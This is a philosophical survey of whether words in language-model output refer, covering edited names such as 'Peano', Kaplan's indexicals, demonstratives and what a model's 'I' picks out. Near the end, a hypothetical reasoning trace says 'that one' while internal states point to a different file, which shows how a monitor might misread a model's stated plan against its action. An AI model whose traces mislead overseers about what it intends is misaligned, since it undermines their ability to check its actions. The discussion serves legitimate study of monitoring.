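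A defender could say that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who do not call pure oxygen "water". Ostertag replies that chemists do not use the word uniformly either. They ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure H₂O, and even in the laboratory they will use a liquid for a warm water bath that would be unsuitable for an experiment sensitive to isotopes. We would have to say which of the chemists' uses other people defer to, and that is hard to do without mentioning what speakers believe or intend.

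The same difficulty arises for names. Every event that involved Peano also involved his left hand, so a causal chain that reaches the man also reaches the hand. Presumably the name stands for the man because the people who introduced it meant to name a person.

One could reply that an explanation doesn't have to answer every possible contrast. Ostertag answers that once everyone knows that the history of "water" also leads back to oxygen, citing that history no longer explains much. This is convincing about how a word first gets its referent, but it is less clear that it matters for those who learn the word later. Whatever made "water" stand for H₂O and not for oxygen happened among people long before language models existed, and a model might inherit the result, as a child does.

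The dispute is then about what inheriting a referent requires. Ostertag cites Kripke's condition that each new speaker must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. He accepts that names in model output refer if models can have such intentions or if reference does not require them, but he doubts that either is true. If reference requires this intention and the model lacks it, "Peano" has no referent before or after the edit. If the model has the intention, the name still refers to Peano after the edit, because the edit gives the model false associations and not a decision to use the name in a new way.

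### What someone who borrows a name must intend

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick and a thin version of the requirement to intend a referent. On the thick version, Luke must intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano. The example rules this out, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. On the thin version, he must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in his community makes it refer to. This intention cannot require conscious thought about communities, since young children refer to people without it. It may still require some implicit sense of being one speaker among others, which Luke has and ants lack. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

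In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to answer it without attributing intentions to models. He is partly replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who compared a language model to a very intelligent octopus that learns to imitate English by eavesdropping on people on land. They argue that the octopus would never know what "coconut" means, however well it used the word, because it has never been on land. Koch objects that on Kripke's account a speaker does not need this kind of contact with things. For the sake of argument, he assumes that models have no mental states, and asks what Kripke's condition then requires.

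Koch treats picking up a name separately from using it later. Later uses are mostly automatic, and nobody forms a new intention to conform to other people's usage every time they say "Obama". For these uses, Koch requires only that the speaker does *not* intend to use the name differently, a condition that a system without intentions meets trivially. Picking up the name takes more, because something has to ensure that the new speaker's use will follow earlier use. An intention does this in a person, and Koch argues that training does it in a model, because developers build models to go on using words as they are used in the training text. Kripke introduced his intention condition to exclude cases like naming an aardvark "Napoleon", but a system that cannot decide to rename anything doesn't need an intention to stop it from doing so.

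Koch thinks that if the argument works for names, it also works for terms for natural and social kinds, such as "gold" and "money". The argument also covers names that a user introduces in a conversation. When a prompt says that Jordan is a server, the model can borrow the name from the user. The borrowing lasts only for that conversation, since most models do not learn permanently from prompts.

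On Koch's account, "Peano" probably still refers to Peano after the edit, because the model has already borrowed the name and has not formed an intention to use it differently. Koch allows that developers could train a system to depart from human usage. If they had swapped the two names throughout training, the mechanism that is supposed to carry over the referent would have been missing from the start.

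Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch overlooks the possibility that a speaker might need an intention to use the name as others do, but one that can stay implicit, like the intentions behind walking or eating. If a woman who had mentioned Obama several times told us, when asked, that she had had no intention to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she was referring to Obama, even though she meets Koch's condition for later uses.

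Green also disputes Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training text. People learn words differently from models, and they use them to describe a beach ball in front of them, to apologise and to give warnings. This objection seems less damaging than the first, because Koch only needs a name's referent to carry over from the training text. That could happen even if people and models learn the name in very different ways or do very different things with it.

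Green argues for a conclusion similar to Koch's using the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing which word is the noun and which is the verb but not what either means, and the words would still mean that the dog barks. If dust on a countertop happened to form the same letters, they would not be words, because grammar had no influence on the pattern. Models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the words they produce have their ordinary meanings.

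This argument is simpler than Koch's and applies to every kind of word, including "if" and "every", but it explains less about any particular name. "Peano" and "Gödel" have the same grammar, so grammatical sensitivity cannot explain why one refers to Peano and the other to Gödel. Green relies on the English language to explain that difference. The edited model would still produce English, so its "Peano" would still refer to Peano.

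Green says that if the training text often uses "Aristotle" for the philosopher and often for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the name is ambiguous in the model's output. The surrounding text will usually favour one of them, but sometimes there may be no fact about which man the name refers to.

### The argument that model output is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, begin their case against all of these views with ambiguity. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention helps to fix what "bat" refers to,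 even when it is practically impossible for her listeners to recognise that intention.

They then extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. A string of letters has no meaning on its own, and it could belong to any number of possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning, but something has to connect a particular use with one set of conventions and not another. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but about footwear in Canadian English, and which of the two Sita is speaking depends on her intentions. Their argument then has two premises:

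1. A word as used on some occasion has a literal meaning only if the right kind of intention lies behind its use.
2. Language models cannot have intentions of that kind.

So the sentence about Peano has no literal meaning when a model writes it. It seems meaningful because readers treat it as if a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this apparent meaning *ersatz meaning*. Readers can still learn from such text, since the pretence often leads them to true beliefs.

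The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are not demanding. In their version of Luke's case, a student called Lucy gets the name from an unreliable web page. Reading the page gives her a concept of Peano, which explains why she later uses the name. That is enough for her to have an implicit intention to use the name as the page did, even if she could never describe that intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye present Mandelkern and Linzen as holding that acquiring a word from a community is sufficient without any intention. However, the published version of *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* leaves open whether some minimal intention is necessary. The real disagreement is about whether a model could have such an intention.

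Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking it could not. A model processes numbers that stand for tokens, and nothing in the process indicates that they represent language rather than, for example, sequences of amino acids. Its training rewards predicting the next token, so any intention it has would be an intention to predict. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means an animal or sports equipment. If so, no internal state of the model could fix a word's referent as Sita's intention does.

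This last claim is true only of the model's first step, before attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which the later vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye worry that when a model tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name will refer to a famous boxer if he is the most frequent source of the name in the training text. A similar reply applies here, because the model also has the customer's details in its prompt, and they affect its internal states.

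Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that even a vector that changes with context could be interpreted in many ways. That is true, but it also seems true of patterns of brain activity. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, and models have internal states that vary with a word's sense and influence what they write. To defend the second premise, they need to identify something that makes Lucy's concept represent Peano and that could not be true of any state of a model.

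On their view, the edit changes nothing at present, because the name has no referent. If a future system had the right kind of concept, its internal states would decide whether the name referred at all. Even then, the edited system might not be able to refer to Gödel by writing "Peano". Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that conventions limit what a speaker can mean by a word, and a reader would have no reason to interpret the name that way.

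### Designers' intentions and the functions of words

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, published on nonsite.org, argues that a model's designers, rather than the model itself, supply the intention a name needs in order to refer. Its author shares both an email account and the first name Samuel with a son. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. The customer filled in a form, the bank set up a system to use it, and their shared purposes fix the referent. Similarly, a thermostat showing the temperature displays a truth because somebody designed it to do so.

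The article agrees with Koch that names in model output can refer, but rejects his explanation. It argues that no chain of communication passes through training, because training uses sentences only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. Those answers describe next-token training accurately in outline, but they cannot settle the philosophical question of whether such training passes on reference.

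An appeal to purpose explains why the sentence about Peano is false and not meaningless. The designers meant the model to produce true sentences, and it failed, just as a faulty thermostat can show the wrong temperature. Purpose less easily explains why the name refers to Peano, because the designers' purpose was general and they may never have thought about him. In the bank's case, the form connects the name with a particular customer, and a model needs some equivalent of that form.

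The article suggests that a model treats names rather like detailed descriptions, as Searle thought people do, which makes the referent depend on the model's internal states. If descriptions decide the referent, the edited model's "Peano" refers to Gödel, because the descriptions now attached to the name fit him. If the designers' purpose has priority, the edit is a malfunction and the name still refers to Peano. The article doesn't say which has priority, but it does hold that a model's origin matters. A perfect duplicate that came together by accident, without designers or human text, would not produce truths, so identical internal states are not sufficient for reference on this view.

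Grindrod also appeals to functions, but to the functions of words. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, he argues that philosophers have been applying the wrong kind of theory. They have used theories of mental content, which explain how thoughts come to be about things, and models may well not meet the conditions these theories set. He prefers theories of linguistic content, which explain how words come to be about things, and words depend on a language that already exists. A model could therefore use words meaningfully without having any thoughts to express.

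Grindrod applies two such theories. The first is Evans's later account of naming practices, which separates the *producers* of a practice, who know the bearer of a name and keep its use attached to the right person, from the *consumers*, who rely on them. Peano's friends and colleagues were producers, and almost everyone who uses his name today is a consumer. Grindrod holds that a model can use a name meaningfully although it cannot be a producer. The second theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains the meaning of a word by its function, roughly the effect that has led people to go on reproducing it. A defective heart still has the function of pumping blood because of what earlier hearts did, and a word can similarly keep its function when someone misuses it.

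The edit does not change the referent on either theory. The edited model is a consumer of the name that has picked up wrong information about Peano, as consumers often do. On Millikan's theory, people have reproduced the name because it helps them talk about Peano, and altering one model does not change that history.

Evans's account gives models a more limited role than Koch's does. If all the producers of a practice disappeared, consumers could keep using the name but could not correct a mistake by checking it against the person. Most human users of "Peano" are now in that position too, so the limitation does not show that a model's use of the name is defective.

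### A general internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, doubt that words refer in the way this debate assumes. They accept that there is a practical reason to want reference, since if "Peano" picks out nobody in a biography written by a model, it is hard to say which of its claims are true. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that the externalist account may suit names and words for natural kinds. But they object to extending it to words like "democracy" and "love", whose histories do not seem to lead back to any object.

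Their deeper objection, which resembles Chomsky's, is that people, not words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' pattern give a reader the same kind of visual data. The difference is that the reader suspects Luke meant something and interprets his message accordingly. Two people understand each other because their separate mental versions of English overlap enough, not because they share a public language whose words have causal links to things.

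Baggio and Murphy challenge externalists with a model trained only on ant trails that spelled out English sentences by accident. They think it is obvious that such a model would have no philosophical importance, even if it wrote as fluently as one trained on Wikipedia. But externalists can use this example to support their view. If the two models had identical internal states and only one produced words that refer, the difference would come from the history of the training text.

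They have a better argument, based on *meta-internalism*, a view they take from the philosophers Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja. Even if the referent of Luke's "Peano" depends on a chain of past uses, there must be a reason why a chain settles it, rather than a description or something else. According to meta-internalism, the chain settles the referent only because of Luke's mental states. For example, if Luke learned that Gödel proved the theorem, he would say that he had been wrong about Peano.

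One could apply this to models by checking how they respond to such corrections. Baggio and Murphy would not accept the result, because they think present models lack the cognitive systems that give human words their meanings. They propose that model output can be *about* things without referring to them. A text is about electrons if a person who wrote it would be writing about electrons. By that standard, the sentence is about Peano both before and after the edit, since a person who wrote it would be writing about Peano. Changing the model's internal states cannot change what the sentence is about if the text stays the same.

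### Where the positions differ

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions in the debate by the kind of meaning they attribute to models and the source of that meaning. *Inferential* meaning consists of relations between expressions, such as the one that lets us infer from "She bought a car" that she bought a vehicle. *Referential* meaning connects expressions with things. Its source may be internal, in a *world model*, Søgaard's term for a broad network of concepts that training leaves in the system, or external, in the training text, the developers and the people who talk to the model. He finds five combinations in the literature and defends a sixth. The last column below adds what each implies about the edited model.

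| Position | Inferential meaning | Source of reference | What "Peano" refers to after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | None | Nothing |
| 3 | Yes | Internal | Gödel |
| 4 | Yes | External | Peano |
| 5 | Yes | External, for chatbots only | Peano, if the model is a chatbot |
| 6 | Yes | Both | Probably Peano |

Søgaard puts Bender and Koller in the first position, Baggio and Murphy in the second, and Koch, along with Mandelkern and Linzen, in the fourth. Baggio and Murphy don't fit the second perfectly, because they think human words don't refer either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closest to the first, since they hold that even "and" is meaningless when a model writes it. Green and Grindrod belong in the fourth, as does the article on designers' intentions, except where it treats names as descriptions. Ostertag challenges an argument for the fourth position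 without settling on a rival, so he does not need a place.

Only the third position clearly implies that the edit changes the referent. Its supporters point out that models of different languages arrange their words in similar patterns, so researchers can line up the patterns and extract a bilingual dictionary without starting from any translations. If a word refers to whatever occupies the matching place in the world, or in some other representation of it, then "Peano" in the edited model refers to Gödel.

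A thought experiment from Hattiangadi and Schoubye poses a problem for this idea, although they use it against a different proposal. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If training text in this language had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model would plausibly learn the same weights from it. The third position would then imply that the two models' words refer to the same things, even though the two communities' words do not. A defender can question whether the case is possible, since people who talked about different things would be very unlikely to write the same sentences. That reply seems fair for a whole language, but it is weaker for a few obscure names whose bearers have similar lives.

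Søgaard rejects the fifth position because it could treat identical models differently. Suppose that training on human feedback leaves a model's weights unchanged because they were already optimal. The chatbot's words would then refer, while those of an exact copy without that training would not, which Søgaard finds absurd. But externalists already accept this kind of result about Oscar and his double. They would still have to explain why this particular difference in history matters, not just why duplicates can differ.

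His own position combines the third and the fourth. He suggests that colour words get their referents more naturally from a world model, and names from chains of communication. For the sentence about Peano, his position agrees with the externalists'. But the edit makes the internal and external sources point to different people, so a combined theory needs a rule for choosing between them. Sorting words by type provides such a rule only for words that clearly belong to a type, so it doesn't cover "that one", which is neither a name nor a colour word.

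## Arguments about what fixes the reference of I, this and that

A name usually has one bearer, and most of the accounts of "Peano" rely on this, because the name's history leads back to the same man whoever uses it. The histories of "I", "here" and "that" don't lead to any particular person, place or thing. Each English speaker uses "I" for a different person, so something about the occasion of use has to supply the referent. Philosophers call these words *indexicals*, and they agree much more about what fixes the referent of "I" than about what fixes the referent of "that".

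### Kaplan's two kinds of meaning

Most work on indexicals starts from Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* introduces the theory with an example in which Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton each say "I am flying". The sentence has the same meaning both times, but they say different things with it, since one of them could be flying while the other is not. Kaplan calls this shared meaning the sentence's *character*, and what a speaker says with the sentence on a particular occasion its *content*.

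Formally, a context is a list of four items:

$$c = \langle c_A, c_P, c_T, c_W \rangle$$

These are an agent (the speaker or writer), a place, a time and a possible world, which is a complete way that things might be. Character and content are both functions:

$$\text{character}: \text{contexts} \to \text{contents} \qquad \text{content}: \text{circumstances} \to \text{extensions}$$

A circumstance is a situation, real or imagined, in which we ask whether what someone said is true. The extension of a sentence is its truth value, and the extension of a word like "I" is an object. The character of "I" takes a context $c$ and returns its agent, $c_A$. The character of "here" returns the place, $c_P$, and that of "now" returns the time, $c_T$. English speakers know these rules, so they can understand "I am flying" on an unsigned postcard without knowing who was flying.

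Kaplan uses two functions because a single one gives the wrong result for "I am here now". It seems that nobody can say this falsely, but it is not a necessary truth. Kaplan was in Portland on 26 March 1977, but he could have been at home. Earlier logicians, including Kaplan, had put the speaker, place, time and world into one list and asked whether a sentence was true at each list. If the lists can combine any person with any place, "I am here now" is false at many of them, and is no more guaranteed to be true than "David Kaplan is in Portland on 26 March 1977". If the person in each list must be at the place at the time, the sentence is true at all of them, but so is "Necessarily, I am here now", which should be false.

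Separating contexts from circumstances solves the problem:

1. Take any context $c$. It represents a possible occasion of speech, so $c_A$ is at $c_P$ at time $c_T$ in $c_W$.
2. The character of "I am here now" returns the content that $c_A$ is at $c_P$ at $c_T$.
3. This content is true in a circumstance $w$ if $c_A$ is at $c_P$ at $c_T$ in $w$.
4. The sentence is true *in the context* if its content is true in $c_W$. By step 1 it is, whichever context we chose.
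5. "Necessarily" keeps the content and looks at other circumstances. In some of them Kaplan is in his garden, so "Necessarily, I am here now" is false.

The content contains the person, not the rule used to identify the person. *Demonstratives* supports this with the sentence "I do not exist". When Kaplan says this, what he says is true of circumstances in which he was never born. If "I" contributed the description "whoever is speaking", the sentence would be true of a circumstance only if someone speaking there did not exist there, which is impossible. Kaplan calls words that work this way *directly referential*.

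Someone who reads a trace in isolation therefore knows the character of every "I" and "now" in it just from knowing English, but may not know the content of any of them.

### Recorded messages and remote guides

Kaplan separates *pure indexicals*, such as "I", "now" and "tomorrow", from *true demonstratives*, such as "this" and "that". The rules of the language and the context alone fix the referent of a pure indexical. A speaker who says "I" refers to himself, and Kaplan holds that "no pointing to another or believing that he is another" can prevent this. A man who wrongly believes he is Napoleon and says "I am Napoleon" therefore makes a false claim about himself. A true demonstrative needs something more, typically a gesture. "Here" is a pure indexical in "I am in here" but a demonstrative in "In two weeks, I will be here", said while pointing at a map.

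Even a pure indexical needs somebody to settle which context counts. Suppose an answering machine plays the message "I am not here now". The argument above implies that nobody could say this truly, yet it is true when a caller hears it, because "now" refers to the time of playback. O'Madagain (2020), in *This is a Paper about Demonstratives*, adds the example of the guide in the film *Jurassic Park* who sits in a control room and tells passengers on a distant bus, "Here you can see T-Rex".

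One response is that the speaker's intention selects the context. This raises the Humpty Dumpty problem, named after the Lewis Carroll character whose words mean whatever he chooses. John, standing in Trafalgar Square, cannot use "I am here now" to say that Bill was in Singapore the year before, however firmly he intends it. Another response is that English has several conventions, with one for recordings and another for conversation. O'Madagain objects that we could then invent a new convention for every awkward case. Children would also have to learn many conventions, yet "this" and "that" are typically among their first ten words. He prefers a single rule that uses the context of the *token* (the particular sound or inscription) rather than that of the person who produced it. This gives the right result for the answering machine and the bus. It also suits written labels such as "Danger: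 this is an electrified fence!", which work when nobody is there to point.

### Perry in the supermarket

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers hope that indexicals will help them understand belief, self-knowledge and the first-person perspective, among other things. The best-known case comes from John Perry's paper *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry circled a tall counter with his trolley. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley, and he stopped to rearrange it.

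Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. He stopped when he came to think "*I* am making a mess". If we replace "I" with another way of picking him out, we can no longer explain why he stopped. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept walking. We would have to add that he believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. In Kaplan's terms, the new thought may have a content that Perry could already have believed under another description, but he now thinks it under a different character.

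Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), reply that this is not special to "I". Someone may rush to help Superman and ignore Clark Kent, because how people act generally depends on how they think of things. A defender of Perry can answer that a belief connecting the two names would lead that person to help Clark Kent too, whereas in Perry's case the connecting belief always seems to need another "I". Both sides agree that the referent alone does not explain the action, which is enough to make the case useful for thinking about models.

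Suppose a model managing a server reads in a log that process 4127 is filling the disk. It writes, "Process 4127 has to stop", and prepares to shut it down. Process 4127 is in fact the model's own script. If the model had written "I have to stop", "I" might have referred to the same thing, but the model would probably have acted differently. A reader could know what every word in this trace refers to and still not know whether the model had noticed that the process was its own script.

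### What "that" needs

In 1977, Kaplan held that a true demonstrative needs an accompanying *demonstration*, usually a pointing gesture that presents an object in a certain way. Without one, the demonstrative is incomplete. A missing demonstration is different from one that fails to single anything out, as when someone hallucinates, or says "that vine" while pointing at two intertwined vines.

The way a demonstration presents its object can make a remark informative. Perry imagines an aircraft carrier in harbour whose middle is hidden behind a tall building. "That is identical to that" is informative if the speaker points first at the bow and then at the stern, but not if the speaker points at the bow both times. Yet in *Demonstratives*, Kaplan holds that the manner of presentation is not part of the content. In his example, he points at Paul and says "He now lives in Princeton". If Paul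 and Charles had swapped places and disguises, the same gesture would have picked out Charles. But what Kaplan actually said was about Paul, so it would be true in that situation as long as Paul still lived in Princeton.

The formal theory needs an addition to handle sentences like "That is taller than that", where the same word has two referents in a single context. One of Kaplan's solutions adds to the context a list of the objects the speaker points at. It treats the two occurrences as different words, $\text{that}_1$ and $\text{that}_2$, which refer to the first and second objects on the list. David Braun instead treats "that" as a single word, and each use of it shifts the context to the next object.

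Gestures alone, however, cannot explain what fixes the reference of "that". Someone who sees a bright flash through the window can ask "What was that?" without moving, and the question is clearly about the flash. Kaplan had already allowed for demonstrations without a gesture, as when someone says "Stop that man" while only one man is rushing to the door, but counting this as a demonstration leaves the notion with very little content.

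In his later essay "Afterthoughts", Kaplan held instead that the referent depends on the *directing intention*, which guides the gesture, and that the gesture only helps the audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may not help with the flash, since someone who makes no gesture has no intention to direct one. Kent Bach's version avoids this problem. On his account, the speaker intends the audience to identify an object by thinking of it in a particular way, and to recognise this intention. The audience might think of the object as *the thing I am pointing at*, or as *the flash we both just saw*.

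A speaker often has more than one relevant intention, and these can pick out different things. Marga Reimer describes an owner who says "This is Fido" with arms open to embrace him. At that moment Fido runs off, and another dog, Spot, rushes in. Reimer thinks the owner has said something false about Spot, despite meaning Fido. Some intentionalists reply that the *proximal* intention, the one that most directly guides the act, has priority. But it is hard to say whether the owner's proximal intention was to indicate the dog now arriving or to indicate Fido, whom the owner took to be arriving. Until we choose between these descriptions, the proposal doesn't determine which dog "this" refers to.

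### Hearers and discourse

Howard Wettstein suggested in 1984 that the referent depends on the cues that a competent, attentive hearer would reasonably take the speaker to be relying on. Jeffrey King's mixed account requires a match between the speaker's intention and what such a hearer would take it to be. King imagines sitting on a crowded beach, watching a woman in the distance, waving vaguely to the south and saying "She is athletic". He thinks "she" has no referent here. *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives* replies that something has certainly gone wrong, but that we cannot tell from our intuitions whether reference has failed or only communication. It also challenges King's choice of a reasonable hearer, rather than the actual one, as the standard. If the aim is to say what speakers must do to be understood, they must deal with inattentive hearers too. But if the actual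 hearer were the standard, nobody could ever misunderstand which thing a demonstrative referred to.

In 2008, Christopher Gauker objected to the view that a speaker's intentions fix reference, on the grounds that hearers have no access to those intentions. They have to rely on cues such as what people have just mentioned, what stands out, where the speaker is pointing and what would make the remark sensible. If these cues are enough to identify the referent, the intention seems unnecessary. If they are not enough, hearers cannot identify a referent that depends on the intention.

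An intentionalist can reply that the cues are evidence of the intention, just as symptoms are evidence of a disease without being the disease. An example from O'Madagain supports this reply. A birdwatcher looks at a large flock and says "That's a Roseate Tern!" to a friend who cannot tell a seagull from a duck. The friend can sensibly ask "Which one are you referring to?", which seems to presuppose that there is an answer. Gauker could say that the friend is asking only which bird the speaker had in mind. The objection shows that intentions make poor public standards, which matters when people disagree about what somebody has committed themselves to, but it doesn't show that intentions play no part in fixing reference.

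Una Stojnić, Matthew Stone and Ernie Lepore tried to explain reference without appealing to speakers' intentions or to hearers. On their *prominence and coherence* theory, the context is a sequence of things ranked by prominence, and a demonstrative refers to whatever is at the top. Linguistic rules update the sequence as the discourse goes on. In "A man walked in. He sat down", the phrase "a man" puts a new item first and moves everything else down, so "he" picks out that item. The relations that make a discourse coherent also change the ranking. For example, if one sentence elaborates on another, the thing named by the object of the earlier sentence may move to the top. A pointing gesture counts as part of the language and places its target first.

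Nowak and Michaelson (2019), in *Discourse and method*, argue that this moves the problem without solving it. A mountain in California has two steep snow-filled channels, the U-notch and the V-notch. Someone stretches out an arm and says "That is the U-notch". The same movement could have been used to point at either channel. The theory treats these as two different gestures that look alike, so we need to know what made this movement one gesture and not the other. Any plausible answer seems to involve the speaker's intentions or the surroundings, which the theory was supposed to do without.

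Remarks made without a gesture are another difficulty for the theory. Its 2013 version counts "That's an omelet", said by somebody watching a cookery programme, as true if a suitable situation with an omelette at its centre exists anywhere. The same analysis would make the remark almost certainly true when somebody says it in a street with no omelettes nearby.

Stojnić and her colleagues compare the choice between gestures to the choice between the meanings of "bank". Standing beside a river may help a hearer work out which word the speaker used, but the river isn't part of that word's meaning. Nowak and Michaelson respond that this explains how hearers find the right interpretation, not what makes it right. Their objection seems decisive for pointing on a mountain. The theory has more to offer for written text, where what is prominent depends largely on earlier sentences, and Nowak and Michaelson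 accept that its machinery may be useful for words that refer back to earlier ones. But something still has to determine how one sentence relates to the next.

### The picture of Carnap

Kaplan devised a standard test for these accounts in his paper "Dthat" (1978). A man points behind him, without looking, at the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung. He says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." Unknown to him, somebody has replaced the Carnap picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president. Kaplan judges, and most philosophers agree, that the man has said something false about the picture of Agnew.

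If gestures fix reference, the man referred to the picture of Agnew, which is the right result. A simple intention theory wrongly implies that he referred to his picture of Carnap, and so said something true, because that was the picture he wanted to talk about. Bach's theory can avoid this mistake, because the man intended his audience to identify the picture *as the one he was pointing at*, which was the picture of Agnew. Kaplan's theory, on which the speaker's directing intention fixes reference, gives the same result if the man intended to point at whatever hung in that place, but not if he intended to point at the Carnap picture.

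On Wettstein's account, a competent hearer who can see the wall will take the man to mean the picture of Agnew. If the man's controlling intention concerned the Carnap picture, King's two conditions seem to leave the demonstrative without a referent, since no hearer would guess that intention. On the coherence theory, the answer depends on whether the movement was a pointing at the picture actually there, and Nowak and Michaelson say the theory cannot settle that from language alone. The intentionalism in *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives* does not cover this case, because it is limited to objects the speaker currently perceives and the man isn't looking at the picture.

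So the case refutes only the crudest intention theory, but it does suggest that something public constrains what a speaker can refer to with "that". O'Madagain strengthens this suggestion with an extreme version, in which somebody stares at a plum, points at it and says "This is the greatest philosopher of the 20th century!" Even if the speaker means Carnap, "this" surely does not refer to him.

### Two files and "that one"

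A user writes to a model: "File B holds the April records and came from the old server. File A holds the March records, and it stopped opening last night. Which should I restore from?" The model's reasoning trace begins, "That one is corrupted, so I will restore from the other."

The wording favours A, because the user mentioned it last and a file that will not open is an obvious thing to call corrupted. But suppose researchers examine the model's internal states and find that, at the words "that one", the model is retrieving information about B, perhaps because training left it with a strong association between old servers and damaged files. They also find that replacing this information with something else changes the rest of the answer, while doing the same for A has no effect.

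| Account | Referent of "that one" | What a reader needs to find this out |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing gesture | None, or A if prominence can replace a gesture | The prompt |
| Speaker's intention | B if the retrieval counts as an intention, otherwise none | The internal states |
| Competent hearer | A | The prompt |
| King's mixed account | None | The prompt and the internal states |
| Prominence and coherence | A | The prompt |

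The intention row is the most uncertain. Disputes about names were about whether a model can intend to use a word as others do, but here the model would need an intention about one particular file. Critics of intentionalism about people say that a three-year-old who uses "this" correctly can hardly have intentions about reference. *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives* replies that we can correctly describe the child as having such an intention even if the child has no concept of reference. Anyone who accepts this reply cannot consistently reject the model's retrieval of B as a referential intention just because the model has no theory of reference, though there may be other grounds for rejecting it. Bach's account demands more, since the model would have to intend a reader to identify B and to recognise that intention, and a trace might not be for any reader. On an account based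 on proximal intentions, the retrieval of B is the natural candidate, although the model may also have had the broader aim of naming the damaged file, which is A.

Intentions may also not govern this use at all. The same paper restricts its thesis to demonstratives whose referents come from outside the discourse. "That one" may refer back to something in the user's message, and even an intentionalist could then accept that the rules of discourse fix its referent. On the coherence theory, the first sentence of the prompt puts B at the top and the second puts A above it, so the sequence becomes $\langle A, B, \dots \rangle$ and "that one" picks out A. "Corrupted" also reads naturally as an explanation of "stopped opening", which supports the same choice.

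The trace sentence alone can't identify the referent on any of these accounts, but they differ on what else a reader needs. If hearers or the discourse fix the referent, the reader needs only the prompt as well. If intentions fix it, a reader who relies on the prompt in this case will confidently pick the wrong file, and only the model's internal states or later behaviour could reveal the mistake.

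Suppose the model then restores from A. If "that one" referred to B, the model did what it had announced, though it had worded the announcement misleadingly. If "that one" referred to A, the model called A corrupted, announced that it would use B, and then used A. Someone monitoring the model would report a badly phrased plan in the first case and a departure from the plan in the second, even though the text and the action are the same. The best report would mention both the public reading and the internal evidence, without treating either as the only possible meaning of the words.

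### What a model's "I" refers to

Under Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to the agent of the context, but it is not obvious what the agent is when a language model uses the word. We can ask this without assuming that models have minds. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), by Murray Shanahan, points out that a model's "I" can refer to something whether or not that thing is a conscious subject.

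The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the alternatives he considers. One is the *model*, an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. It does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. Another is a *physical instance*, a piece of hardware running the model. But one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, while each machine serves many other conversations at the same time. If "I" referred to the hardware, its referent could change between two replies to the same user.

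A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that Chalmers compares it to an online shopping cart, which many computers around the world maintain but is still a real thing that a shopper can use. Some services switch between models during a conversation, so Chalmers ultimately prefers a *thread*, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversational history from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him describing the link between these instances as "roughly a 'memory' relation".

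Whether a sentence is true can depend on which of these candidates "I" refers to. If a model writes "I have never seen this code before", the sentence may be true of the virtual instance, which began an hour ago, but false of the model, whose training text may have included the code.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation persists as a mind would. He thinks only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention mechanism carries much richer information forward. In Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this also favours the virtual instance over the thread, presumably because a new model inherits the text of a conversation but not the old model's internal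 states.

This is good evidence that a lot happens inside a conversation, but it does not fully answer Birch. As Levy and colleagues stress, the same model would compute the same stored states again from the same text. The transcript and the weights therefore determine everything the connections carry. Whether that counts as a thin or a rich link depends on whether we care about the information or the process that uses it.

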